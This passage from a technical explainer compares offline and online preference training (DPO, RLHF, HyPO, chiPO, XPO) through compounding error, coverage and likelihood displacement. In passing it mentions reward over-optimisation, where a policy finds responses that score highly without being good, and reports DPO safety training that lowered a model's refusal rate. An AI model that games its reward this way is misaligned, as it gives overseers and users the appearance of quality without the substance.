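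The result is surprising because the systems are stable, which here means that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast, both when the system runs by itself and when the expert controls it. The expert is also deterministic, and its actions vary smoothly with the state. Learning is hard because the learner doesn't know how the system responds. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert, and the recordings are not enough to tell which one the learner faces. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would imitate either expert poorly. Any smooth compromise destabilises at least one of the two systems, and small errors then compound.

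In a simulation of such a system, ordinary behaviour cloning drifted badly. Feeding the system random inputs, or none, gave larger errors at first but better final results than every learned policy. The theorem applies to any method that learns only from the expert's recordings and returns a smooth policy of this simple type, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning.

Several remedies work without interaction. A policy can avoid the exponential growth by committing to a sequence of actions at a time or by making its randomness depend on the state. In the same simulation, diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, drifted less than plain cloning, and executing their actions in blocks of four or eight reduced the drift further. Plain cloning also succeeds if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the states. Pomerleau did this by shifting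 and rotating his camera images. Simchowitz and colleagues find that the problem is unavoidable for methods restricted to recordings only when the system itself may be unstable.

This exponential growth does not carry over directly to text, because a model that chooses among a finite set of tokens can pick exactly the token the expert would have picked, and usually does if it has learned well. Simchowitz and colleagues describe compounding in the discrete case as at most polynomial in the horizon. The bounds for discrete actions rely on steps without error, so they are not useful for an action like a steering angle, which will almost never match the expert's exactly. But not every continuous task behaves like their worst case, as the flat results on Walker2d, a robot with continuous actions, show.

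### Estimates built on other estimates

People sometimes also use "compounding error" for a problem in offline reinforcement learning that has a different cause. The data there consist of recorded states, actions and rewards, and many algorithms use them to learn a value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The usual training target is the reward just received plus the highest estimated value available in the next state $s'$:

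$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

The maximum is taken over every possible action, including those that nobody took in the recordings. The estimates for those actions are guesses, and taking the maximum tends to select one that is too high. If ten untried actions are all truly worth 0, and their estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will average about 0.15. That excess enters the target for the previous step, where another maximum adds more, and so on back to the start. After 100 steps, the estimated value of the first action can be about 15 too high.

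This overestimation happens during training, before the policy has acted, whereas covariate shift causes errors when the policy acts. Fresh data help because when the policy tries an overrated action, the observed reward shows that the estimate was too high, which a fixed dataset cannot do.

DPO's target is a rater's stored choice between two complete responses, so it does not depend on the model's estimate of a later step's value.

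## Whether the argument carries over to preferences

The bounds on compounding error describe a learner that copies an expert's actions. Preference training has no such expert, because raters compare finished responses, often written by a model, and nobody records what the right next token would have been. Swamy and colleagues claim that DPO still suffers from compounding errors, based on one small example that they call informal.

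### A sentence with two blanks

A model fills the two blanks in "The (A) orbits around the (B)" with Earth, Sun or Moon, so the horizon is $H = 2$. The dataset contains a single comparison, in which "The Moon orbits around the Earth" was preferred to "The Moon orbits around the Sun".

The example fixes the probability that the first word is Moon at $1-\varepsilon$ and the probability that it is Earth at $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ represents the remaining error from limited data, imperfect optimisation or too restricted a model. Two candidate policies choose the second word. Policy $\pi_1$ always writes Earth, while policy $\pi_2$ writes Earth after Moon but Sun after Earth. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the probabilities are as follows.

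| Completed sentence | Under $\pi_1$ | Under $\pi_2$ | Place in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Moon orbits around the Earth | 0.9 | 0.9 | Preferred |
| The Moon orbits around the Sun | 0 | 0 | Dispreferred |
| The Moon orbits around the Moon | 0 | 0 | Absent |
| The Earth orbits around the Earth | 0.1 | 0 | Absent |
| The Earth orbits around the Sun | 0 | 0.1 | Absent |
| The Earth orbits around the Moon | 0 | 0 | Absent |
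| Any sentence that starts with the Sun | 0 | 0 | Absent |

The policies agree on the probabilities of both recorded sentences. They differ only in the tenth of responses that start with the wrong word, which $\pi_1$ finishes as nonsense and $\pi_2$ finishes as a true statement. Any loss that depends only on the probabilities of the recorded sentences therefore has the same value for both policies. DPO's loss is one example, but Swamy and colleagues stress that the problem affects every offline method.

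DPO's loss depends on even less than the two probabilities. Both recorded sentences start with Moon, so the probability of that word cancels when the loss compares them:

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{Moon})\,\pi(\text{Earth}\mid\text{Moon})}{\pi(\text{Moon})\,\pi(\text{Sun}\mid\text{Moon})} = \log\frac{\pi(\text{Earth}\mid\text{Moon})}{\pi(\text{Sun}\mid\text{Moon})}.$$

The same cancellation happens in the reference policy's term. A policy that wrongly started with Earth 90% of the time would therefore have the same loss as one that did so 10% of the time. This comparison doesn't discourage the first mistake or affect what the policy should do after it.

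Fixed comparisons can therefore leave a policy's behaviour after a mistake undetermined. That is a real weakness, but showing that errors compound also requires showing how fast the total error grows with $H$. If a false sentence counts as one error, the expected error is 0.1 under $\pi_1$ and 0 under $\pi_2$, and there is no third word for the mistake to affect. Swamy and colleagues add that longer horizons make the problem worse because there are more steps at which to deviate, but they don't prove a rate. More chances to deviate would by themselves give linear growth. Quadratic growth needs the further assumption, which Ross and Bagnell made for imitation, that the policy keeps failing after its first mistake. The recorded comparison is equally consistent with that assumption and with a policy that always recovers.

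The tie also does not mean that DPO will select the bad policy. A model trained on ordinary text probably already continues "The Earth orbits around the" with "Sun". Raising the probability of "Earth" after "Moon" might not change this, or it might make "Earth" more likely everywhere. The loss does not determine which happens, so the outcome depends on how the network generalises.

The tie also depends on the dataset. One comparison in which "The Earth orbits around the Sun" beat "The Earth orbits around the Earth" would break it. An expert's demonstrations seldom include a mistake and what follows it, but preference data often do, because developers commonly sample the responses from a model. If both responses in every pair came from a policy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about 190 of 1,000 pairs would include a sentence starting with "The Earth", and in about 10 pairs both sentences would.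 The starting model's frequent mistakes are therefore much less of a problem than they would be in the driving analogy. The data may still lack rare mistakes and mistakes that appear only after training has changed the policy.

In a footnote, Swamy and colleagues say that repeating DPO with frequently collected batches of new preferences would probably mitigate the problem. The problem in the example therefore comes from never updating the dataset, not from the DPO loss itself.

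### What the judge has to know

An online learner generates the missing sentences itself. About one in ten of its responses starts with "Earth", and a judge then evaluates the whole sentence. Swamy and colleagues expect that any "post-Copernican" preference or reward model could tell the two policies apart. The information missing from the recorded comparison thus comes from the judge's knowledge of astronomy.

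That matters because developers may have fitted the reward model to the same comparison. Suppose three reward models each give the preferred sentence a score of 1 and the other a score of −1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each assigns the rater's choice a probability of 88%, so they fit the data equally well. They differ in how they score sentences that nobody compared.

| How the reward model scores a sentence | "Earth orbits Earth" | "Earth orbits Sun" | Average score of $\pi_1$ | Average score of $\pi_2$ |
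|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a stored score, or 0 if the sentence is new | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| By the last word: Earth is good, Sun is bad | 1 | −1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| By whether the sentence is true | −1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

With stored scores, online training, like DPO, favours neither policy. If the reward model had instead learned to look at the last word, online training would favour $\pi_1$, which is worse than the offline result, where the loss was the same for both policies. Only the reward model that scores truth gives the hoped-for result. Training on fresh responses lets the reward model score the policy's own mistakes, but this helps only if it scores them correctly when they are unlike anything in its training data.

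The policy must also sample the better continuation. As defined, $\pi_1$ never writes Sun, so no judge would see the repaired sentence among its outputs. A policy that chose Sun after Earth 5% of the time would produce that sentence once in 200 responses, and training could then reinforce it.

There is some evidence that separately trained reward models generalise better than policies. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, by Swamy and a partly different group of co-authors, tested several scoring models trained on the same human comparisons of summaries, starting from the same fine-tuned model. One was an ordinary reward model that outputs a single number, another was a policy that scored each summary by its log-probability, and a third used the reward implied by DPO. The test measured the likelihood each model gave to raters' choices in held-out data, where guessing scores 0.5. With 1.4 billion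 parameters, the ordinary reward model reached 0.593, the policy 0.567 and DPO 0.526. The order was the same with 2.8 billion.

These likelihoods depend partly on how confident the predictions are, so they aren't a pure measure of ranking ability. In a second test that avoids this problem, each scoring model picked the best of up to 25 summaries generated by a policy, and GPT-4o compared the chosen summaries with human-written ones. When there were enough summaries to choose from, the scoring models ranked in the same order, with the ordinary reward model best. This test is close to what online training requires, because the summaries came from a policy and not from the preference dataset. But a reward model can be better than DPO's implied reward and still be unreliable. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* cites the well-known problem of over-optimisation, in which a policy finds responses that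 score highly without being good, as a sign that neither kind of model generalises especially well.

### Two routes to the same optimum

The reward model and the policy start from the same model and learn from the same comparisons, so it is odd that the reward model should contain more information than the policy. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that, under ideal conditions, using a separate reward model gives no advantage, and online and offline training have the same solution.

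The proof uses the fact that any policy can double as a reward model. Its score for a response is the response's log-probability, which is a sum over tokens:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \log\pi(y\mid x) = \sum_{h}\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h).$$

Suppose that the available reward models express exactly the same set of functions as these policy scores, and every training stage finds its best solution. Suppose also, for now, that there is no reference policy, and reinforcement learning maximises the reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. The argument then has three steps.

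1. Offline training selects the policy $\hat\pi$ whose scores best predict the recorded comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model.
2. Online training first selects the reward model that best predicts the same comparisons. This is the same problem over the same set of functions, so the solution is $\hat r(x,y) = \log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$.
3. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the average of $\hat r$ plus entropy. Substituting for $\hat r$ gives

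$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = -\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi\big].$$

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. The best choice is therefore $\pi = \hat\pi$, the policy that offline training already found.

A companion theorem brings back the reference policy and shows that, when $\beta = 1$, DPO has the same solution as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. It also assumes realisability, which means that the class of policies the model can express contains a policy that minimises the DPO loss over all possible policies, and one that does the same for the loss without a reference. The fitted reward then equals the log-ratio between DPO's best policy and the reference policy, apart from a constant for each prompt. Substituting this reward into the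 penalised objective again gives a negative KL divergence, now from DPO's policy.

Both theorems hold for every horizon. The best DPO policy and the best online policy are the same, so if one makes errors that compound over a long response, the other does too. Under these assumptions, compounding error cannot explain why online training does better.

The theorems also hold however poorly the dataset covers the possible responses. This is consistent with the example of the Moon and the Earth, because poor coverage leaves several policies tied as optimal, and the same policies are tied offline and online. Suppose that a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and that raters compared only A with B, choosing A 80% of the time. Offline, every policy that makes A four times as likely as B is optimal, whatever probability it gives to C. Online, the fitted reward of A exceeds that of B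 by $\log 4$, and any reward for C fits the data equally well. Each choice of reward for C leads to one of the policies that are optimal offline. The original proofs assumed unique solutions for simplicity, but the version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* submitted to ICLR 2026 states the theorems for sets of solutions.

In the orbit example, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are tied offline, and they remain tied online under the reward model with stored scores. Even when the offline and online solution sets are identical, real training runs can end at different members of the set. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) reports that, among the many solutions to a new task, on-policy reinforcement learning favoured those closest in KL divergence to the starting model, while supervised fine-tuning could end up arbitrarily far from it. If the starting model already answered correctly that the Earth orbits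 the Sun, this tendency would favour $\pi_2$. But the comparison was with supervised fine-tuning, and DPO has its own pull towards the reference policy, so the result may not carry over.

An online algorithm can also outperform an offline one when reward models and policies express the same functions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs such a case, in which RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well but online DPO does better than either. The policies in this case come from a bounded family. When both responses in each pair come from the current policy, online DPO's updates push that policy to the edge of the family, where the true reward is higher than at offline DPO's only solution. In general, if no available policy fits every comparison, the best compromise depends on which pairs enter the loss. The theorems don't cover this case because they concern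 a reward model fitted to the original pairs and then optimised exactly.

### Whether sampling adds information

The more general argument behind the theorems uses the data processing inequality, a result from information theory which implies that no computation on a dataset can increase the information it carries about its source. Here the source is people's preferences, and fitting a reward model to their comparisons can lose some of that information. Sampling new responses from the policy and scoring them with this reward model cannot restore what was lost or add anything new. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* adds that fresh samples aren't necessary in principle. Given the reward model, one could compute the best policy by working back to the prompt from every possible finished response, but there are too many responses for this to be practical.

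The argument doesn't apply to driving with DAgger, where the road and the expert both supply new information. It does apply to preference training when the judge learned only from the same comparisons and the same starting model as the policy. A person who reads the new responses adds information, and so does a program that runs the model's code or a stronger model trained on other data. The frequent batches of new preferences in the footnote by Swamy and colleagues would also add information. The post-Copernican judge may or may not, depending on where it learned its astronomy. If it learned it from the pretraining it shares with the policy, DPO also started with that knowledge.

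Even if redundant samples add no information, they might help a learner with limited computing power use the information it already has. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compares this to a Sudoku puzzle, where filling in more squares makes the rest easier even if the original clues already determined the answer. The theorems exclude this benefit by assuming perfect optimisation. In the accompanying experiments, online DPO beat offline DPO although both used the same human data. Swamy and his co-authors attribute the difference to a generation-verification gap, in which judging a good answer is easier to learn than producing one.

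### Mistakes that stay in the text

The usual argument for letting a learner act is that it sees its own mistakes and learns to recover from them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* questions whether this makes sense for a language model, which can only add tokens unless it somehow gains the ability to backtrack. A van that has drifted can return to the middle of the lane, after which the drift no longer matters, but a false sentence stays in a response to the end. The possible texts form a tree whose branches never rejoin, so a model that has made a mistake can never reach the state it would have reached without it.

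A model can recover from an error without returning to an earlier state. In text, whether an error is recoverable depends on how the judge scores the finished response. A model that has named Sydney as the capital of Australia can go on to say that this was wrong and that the capital is Canberra. In the orbit example, policy $\pi_2$ follows the wrong first word, Earth, with Sun, which makes the sentence true without deleting anything.

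Whether that counts as a recovery depends on the prompt. If the task is to write any true sentence about orbits, the wrong first word does no harm once Sun follows it. If the user asked what orbits the Earth, "The Earth orbits around the Sun" does not answer the question, and no second word can fix that. When a judge marks only the final answer to a long calculation, the model can notice a slip and redo the step, losing only a few tokens. A one-word answer leaves no room for such a correction, and a short summary leaves little. The main summarisation experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* had a limit of 53 tokens, so the objection applies more to them than to long reasoning.

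Correcting mistakes later in a response also limits what Bagnell called the effective horizon. If a model has a 20% chance of correcting a mistake at each sentence, the damage lasts five sentences on average, however long the response is, so total error grows only linearly with its length.

To learn such corrections from preferences, a model needs comparisons between responses that handle a mistake differently. A fixed dataset can contain these comparisons, and online training can generate them if the policy sometimes corrects itself by chance and the judge rewards it for doing so. If the judge penalises a corrected error as heavily as an uncorrected one, the reward doesn't favour recovering from the error, though it still favours avoiding it.

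Online training has the separate benefit of helping the policy avoid errors, and the objection about tokens doesn't apply to this benefit. The orbit example excluded it by fixing $\varepsilon$. In an ordinary online run, a competent judge would prefer "The Moon orbits around the Earth" to "The Earth orbits around the Earth", and training would make the wrong first word less likely. The policy would improve without learning what to write after a mistake.

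## Coverage and the cost of learning from fixed comparisons

Offline and online training can have the same optimum but need very different numbers of comparisons to get near it. Theorists attribute much of this difference to coverage, which measures how well the data include the responses that a target policy would give. When coverage is poor, an offline method needs many more comparisons or must produce a more cautious policy.

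### How coverage depends on length

The strictest definition takes the largest ratio between a response's probability under the target policy $\pi$ and its probability under the policy that produced the data, here the reference policy:

$$C_{\max}(\pi) = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

If $\pi$ gives a response half the time and the reference policy gives it 1% of the time, the ratio is 50. The data then contain little information about a response that $\pi$ gives often.

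The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the ratios also multiply. A ratio of 1.05 at each of 200 tokens gives $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000, for the whole response. At 400 tokens it gives about 300 million. The harm from poor coverage can therefore grow exponentially with the horizon, even if no mistake leads to another.

This is a worst case, because a single response sets the maximum even if the policy almost never gives it. Suppose that at every step the reference policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability, while $\pi$ gives one of them 52.5%. The response made up only of favoured tokens has the ratio of 17,000, but $\pi$ produces it about once in $10^{56}$ attempts. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use a milder measure, the average ratio over the responses that $\pi$ actually gives:

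$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

In the example, the average ratio is $0.525\times1.05 + 0.475\times0.95 = 1.0025$ per token, which multiplies to only about 1.65 over 200 tokens.

The average is large again if the policy always writes one particular text. If the reference policy gives each of that text's 200 tokens a probability of about 95%, it writes the exact text once in 17,000 samples, and both measures equal 17,000. But the reference policy may often write equally good texts with slightly different wording. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* accounts for this by comparing how much the features of responses vary under the two policies. Suppose that judges care only about politeness, and that the reference policy is polite 1% of the time and the target policy 50%. The variances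 are 0.0099 and 0.25, so the coverage term, which is their ratio, is about 25 at any length. How fast coverage worsens with length in a real model therefore depends on which features of the responses matter to the judge, and nobody knows exactly which ones do.

### A response that nobody compared

A small example shows how a gap in coverage affects DPO. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the policy stores one adjustable score for each, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Raters compare only A with B and prefer A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 1. C's true reward is 1 below B's. With $\beta = 0.5$, training until the DPO loss reaches its minimum gives the following probabilities.

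| Response | Reference policy | After DPO | Best policy for the true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| C, never compared | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

DPO raises A's score and lowers B's by the same amount, leaving C's unchanged. Because B started with most of the probability, lowering its score frees more probability than A gains, and the rest goes to C. The probability of C, the worst response, rises by half even though the data contain no evidence in its favour.

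Reinforcement learning against a reward model that scores C halfway between A and B produces the same policy as DPO. In online DPO, C would make up about 15% of the next round's responses, and a competent judge could rate it lower.

*The Importance of Online Data* constructs a more extreme case, in which the reference policy produces A and B but never C. Suppose the DPO policy's implied rewards for A and B are both too low by 0.1. The policy still predicts every comparison between A and B perfectly, because the errors cancel. With $\beta = 0.1$, however, both responses have only $e^{-1}$, or 37%, of the probability they should have, and the remaining 63% goes to C. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, and so is the shortfall on the penalised objective. This could happen with a neural network, because an update for A or B also changes its other outputs, but not with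 a simple table of scores, where C's score would never change.

### What the KL penalty requires

From this construction, *The Importance of Online Data* concludes that offline methods like DPO need global coverage, meaning a finite bound $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ on the largest ratio for every possible policy. If the reward implied by DPO has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference policy's responses, the shortfall is then at most on the order of $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the bound replaces $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ with the largest ratio among policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference policy, which is smaller.

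The divergence is limited because the penalty applies to newly sampled responses. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R'/\beta$, which is 20 for $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$. DPO's loss sets no such limit because it depends only on recorded responses.

The result depends on the reward model's scores being bounded. This assumption is realistic because developers commonly clip or normalise rewards, but an unbounded reward model could fail on C just as badly as DPO. The bound also explains why the separation doesn't contradict the equivalence theorems. Those theorems require reward models and policies to express the same functions, and DPO's implied reward has no natural bound.

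A small KL divergence does not guarantee good coverage either. A policy that usually matches the reference but 1% of the time gives a response whose reference probability is $e^{-100}$ has a divergence below 1, yet the largest ratio of its probabilities to the reference's is about $10^{41}$. The guarantee for reinforcement learning is useful only if such policies are ruled out, so its advantage depends on an assumption about the starting model as well as on the algorithm.

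The same paper tests hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), which uses fresh responses but no new judgements. HyPO combines the DPO loss on recorded comparisons with a KL penalty estimated on the policy's current responses. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 judged the win rate to be 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO. The KL divergence from the reference policy was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 46.4% with HyPO and 42.2% with DPO. Some of the benefit of online training can therefore come from better control of drift, without feedback on the policy's new mistakes. HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO on the task, so control of drift probably doesn't explain the whole benefit.

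### When the preferred response becomes less likely

In the table, DPO at least made the preferred response more likely. But DPO often makes it less likely, as it did in Lambert's training run. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls during training along with the loss. They call it benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

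Their simplest experiments use one prompt and single-token responses. The prompt contains a statement, and the response indicates agreement or disagreement. They gave OLMo-1B, a small open model, supervised fine-tuning on "No", then trained it with DPO to prefer "No" to "Never". On average over ten runs with different prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", probability shifted to "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Compounding over steps cannot explain these results, because a one-token response has no later steps.

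The cause is how the network represents similar responses. A language model scores each token by how well its internal state matches that token's vector. Training on a pair moves the state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors, so whatever the vectors share cancels out. As a simplification, suppose the relevant vectors differ only in how negative they are: 2 for "Never", 1 for "No" and −1 for "Yes". The model can then favour "No" over "Never" only by making its state less negative, which helps "Yes" even more than "No".

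| Token | Before training | After one unit of movement | After two units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Never (dispreferred) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| Yes (never compared) | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.76 |

"No" goes from 8.5 to 63 times as likely as "Never", so the DPO loss falls throughout, but the model ends up mostly answering "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $h^+$ be the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred response and $h^-$ the same sum for the dispreferred one. The score is

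$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle h^+, h^-\rangle - \lVert h^+\rVert^2,$$

and a higher value means that the model represents the two responses more similarly. This matters for safety training. When they used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, as probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the decline, and did so more effectively than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses.

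Displacement can still occur when the pairs are sampled from the policy itself, a case the analysis also covers. Two samples from one model may be more alike than responses from different models. Repeated rounds should still help, because responses that gained probability will appear in later samples.

Displacement can also be useful. In a simulation in *The Importance of Online Data*, 16 features described 100 possible responses, and the comparisons covered only half of the responses, leaving out the best one. DPO lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response, because the features let it generalise correctly. A fall in the preferred response's probability is therefore a warning sign only when the probability moves to worse responses.

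### Why each round improves the next

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* works out how much labelling fresh samples save in a simple form of online DPO. In each round, the judge compares $n$ pairs of responses from the current policy, and a new policy is trained on these pairs alone with the DPO loss. The reference policy remains the starting model throughout.

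The analysis assumes policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big),$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed list of features and training adjusts only their weights $\theta$. The target is the policy that maximises the true reward minus the KL penalty. Let $r$ be the distance between the current weights and the target's, and let $C(r)$ be the worst feature coverage of the target by any policy within that distance. At the target itself $C(0) = 1$, and in general $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$.

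An offline learner gets all its pairs from the starting policy, at a distance of up to $R$. Whatever algorithm it uses, there are targets for which its expected error is at least on the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C(R)}{n}}.$$

For the on-policy method, the distance after each round depends on the distance before it. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$r_{k+1}\approx\sqrt{\frac{C(r_k)}{n}}.$$

A policy closer to the target produces more informative pairs, which bring the next policy closer still. To see how quickly, suppose $C(r) = e^{2r}$, with a starting distance of 3 and 403 pairs per round.

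| Round | Distance before | Coverage term | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 403 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 7.4 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 0.057 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 1.1 | 0.053 |

The four rounds use about 1,600 pairs in total. By the same formula, an offline learner with 1,600 pairs from the starting policy would have an error of about 0.5, and it would need about 145,000 pairs to reach 0.053. By the fourth round coverage is nearly perfect, so the error falls further only if the batches grow.

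For a target error of $\varepsilon$, the offline learner needs on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, and the on-policy learner needs on the order of the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C(R)\ln(R/\varepsilon)$. With all constants and $R$ set to one and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the coverage term $C(R)$ is multiplied by 10,000 offline and by 4.6 on-policy. Comparing these two factors overstates the saving, because the on-policy learner also needs at least $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. With the same $\varepsilon$, $R = 4$ and a coverage term of 1,000, offline training needs about 10 million pairs and on-policy training about 160,000. The advantage is small if the starting policy already covers the target well.

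The horizon $H$ does not appear in this argument because the analysis treats a whole response as one action. The same formulas apply to a one-word answer and a long essay. Online training can therefore have a large advantage even when early mistakes do not make later ones more likely. Length can still matter through $C(R)$, which may grow as responses get longer. An experiment showing that the online advantage increases with response length would therefore not be enough to show that errors compound.

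### Assumptions and experiments

The theorem assumes a judge that follows the Bradley-Terry model and reports the true preferences in every round. With a flawed judge, such as a reward model fitted once to old comparisons, the policy converges to the judge's preferences instead. The target must belong to the family of policies with fixed features, and its responses must vary in every feature direction. Coverage must also improve fairly regularly as the policy approaches the target. Each batch must be larger than a threshold proportional to $C(R)$, because the policy learns too little from a smaller first batch to improve the second. A neural network changes its features as it trains, so these rates describe a simplified model of fine-tuning. The offline bound is a worst case, and a real dataset may be much more informative.

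The accompanying experiments used fixed reward models as judges. In the larger experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The offline run made three passes over its data, and the on-policy run had three rounds. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compares each answer with one of its own. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the GPT-4 model's bias toward long answers.

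| Policy | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.97 | 31.37 |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.26 | 41.18 |
| On-policy DPO, round 1 | 39.83 | 37.64 |
| On-policy DPO, round 2 | 43.16 | 40.99 |
| On-policy DPO, round 3 | 45.44 | 43.54 |

On-policy training was behind after one round but ahead by 2 to 4 points after three. However, offline DPO scored higher on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods (57.2 against 55.5), and the two scored practically the same on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. In a smaller summarisation experiment with five runs, offline DPO levelled off early and sometimes got worse after its first pass, while on-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds.

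These results are consistent with the theory's prediction of steady gains, but they don't measure coverage. The on-policy runs also used new labelled pairs in every round, while the offline runs reused the same ones. An offline run with as many distinct labelled pairs as the on-policy runs, all sampled from the starting model, would show how much of the gain came from having more labels.

Fresh samples don't guarantee improvement either. REBEL, a related on-policy method that fits differences in reward, rose to a length-controlled win rate of 43.8% in its third round and fell to 42.9% by its fifth. It uses the latest policy as the reference in every round, so the effect of the reward accumulates and pushes the policy towards a single highest-scoring response. A version that subtracts the reward already reflected in the policy was still improving in the fifth round, when its win rate reached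 44.1%.

### Pessimism and planned samples

An offline learner can respond to poor coverage by distrusting high rewards for rare responses. Theorists call this pessimism. Huang and colleagues build it into DPO with a change of one line. If $z$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to that under the reference, DPO takes the implied reward to be $\beta\log z$, while chi-squared preference optimisation ($\chi$PO) uses

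$$\beta\,(z + \log z).$$

The extra $z$ penalizes large departures from the reference policy much more heavily. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy under the KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, while the limit under $\chi$PO is about 11.

An example with four responses, two of them rare, illustrates the benefit. A dataset of ten pairs has a 12% chance of containing neither rare response, and then the learner can't tell from the data which of the two is good and which is bad. If it guesses wrongly, the same mistaken rewards lead to very different policies with $\beta = 0.1$.

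| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Mistaken reward | DPO | $\chi$PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, acceptable | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Rare, good | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rare, bad | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Common, bad | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average true reward | 0.30 | | | 0.03 | 0.36 |

DPO ends up far worse than the starting model, while $\chi$PO improves on it slightly. Raising $\beta$ makes DPO safer, but it also makes DPO learn less from correct rewards. Huang and colleagues show that in a version of this problem, no value of $\beta$ works well.

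In general, $\chi$PO's shortfall against any chosen policy $\pi^*$ is on the order of $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}/n}$, leaving out factors for the reward range and the number of available policies. The data need to cover only $\pi^*$ well, not every policy. This weakens the case that offline learning must fail wherever DPO does. But a pessimistic method cannot find good responses that are missing from the data, and the lower bound for offline learners applies to $\chi$PO too. The guarantee also assumes that preferences follow a hidden score. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve it for general preferences, which may be cyclic.

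Another way to reduce the number of comparisons needed is to choose better responses for labelling. In the politeness example, a dataset with equal numbers of polite and impolite responses would be far more informative than samples from a model that is polite 1% of the time. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* generalises this with an optimal design, a sampling distribution that minimises the largest uncertainty about any response. Half of each batch comes from the design and half from the current policy. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs no longer depends on the starting model's coverage. Developers can compute the design before training, but they need to know the relevant features and solve a separate problem for every prompt, which is impractical for a large language model. Like Pomerleau's shifted camera images, the design deliberately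 adds examples that the data would otherwise lack, although the second round still uses the learner's own responses.

### Exploration

On-policy sampling also has a coverage problem, because the data contain only responses that the policy already produces. If the best response has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 pairs have about a 2% chance of including it. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) construct a problem with two responses in which online DPO can remain well short of the optimum for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds of one pair each. For $\beta = 0.01$, that is about 134,000 rounds. Offline DPO fails on the same problem. The steady improvement described above is consistent with this result, because it begins only once a batch is large enough given the starting model's coverage.

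Their remedy, exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), deliberately seeks out unfamiliar responses. Each pair contains one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, and the loss has an additional term

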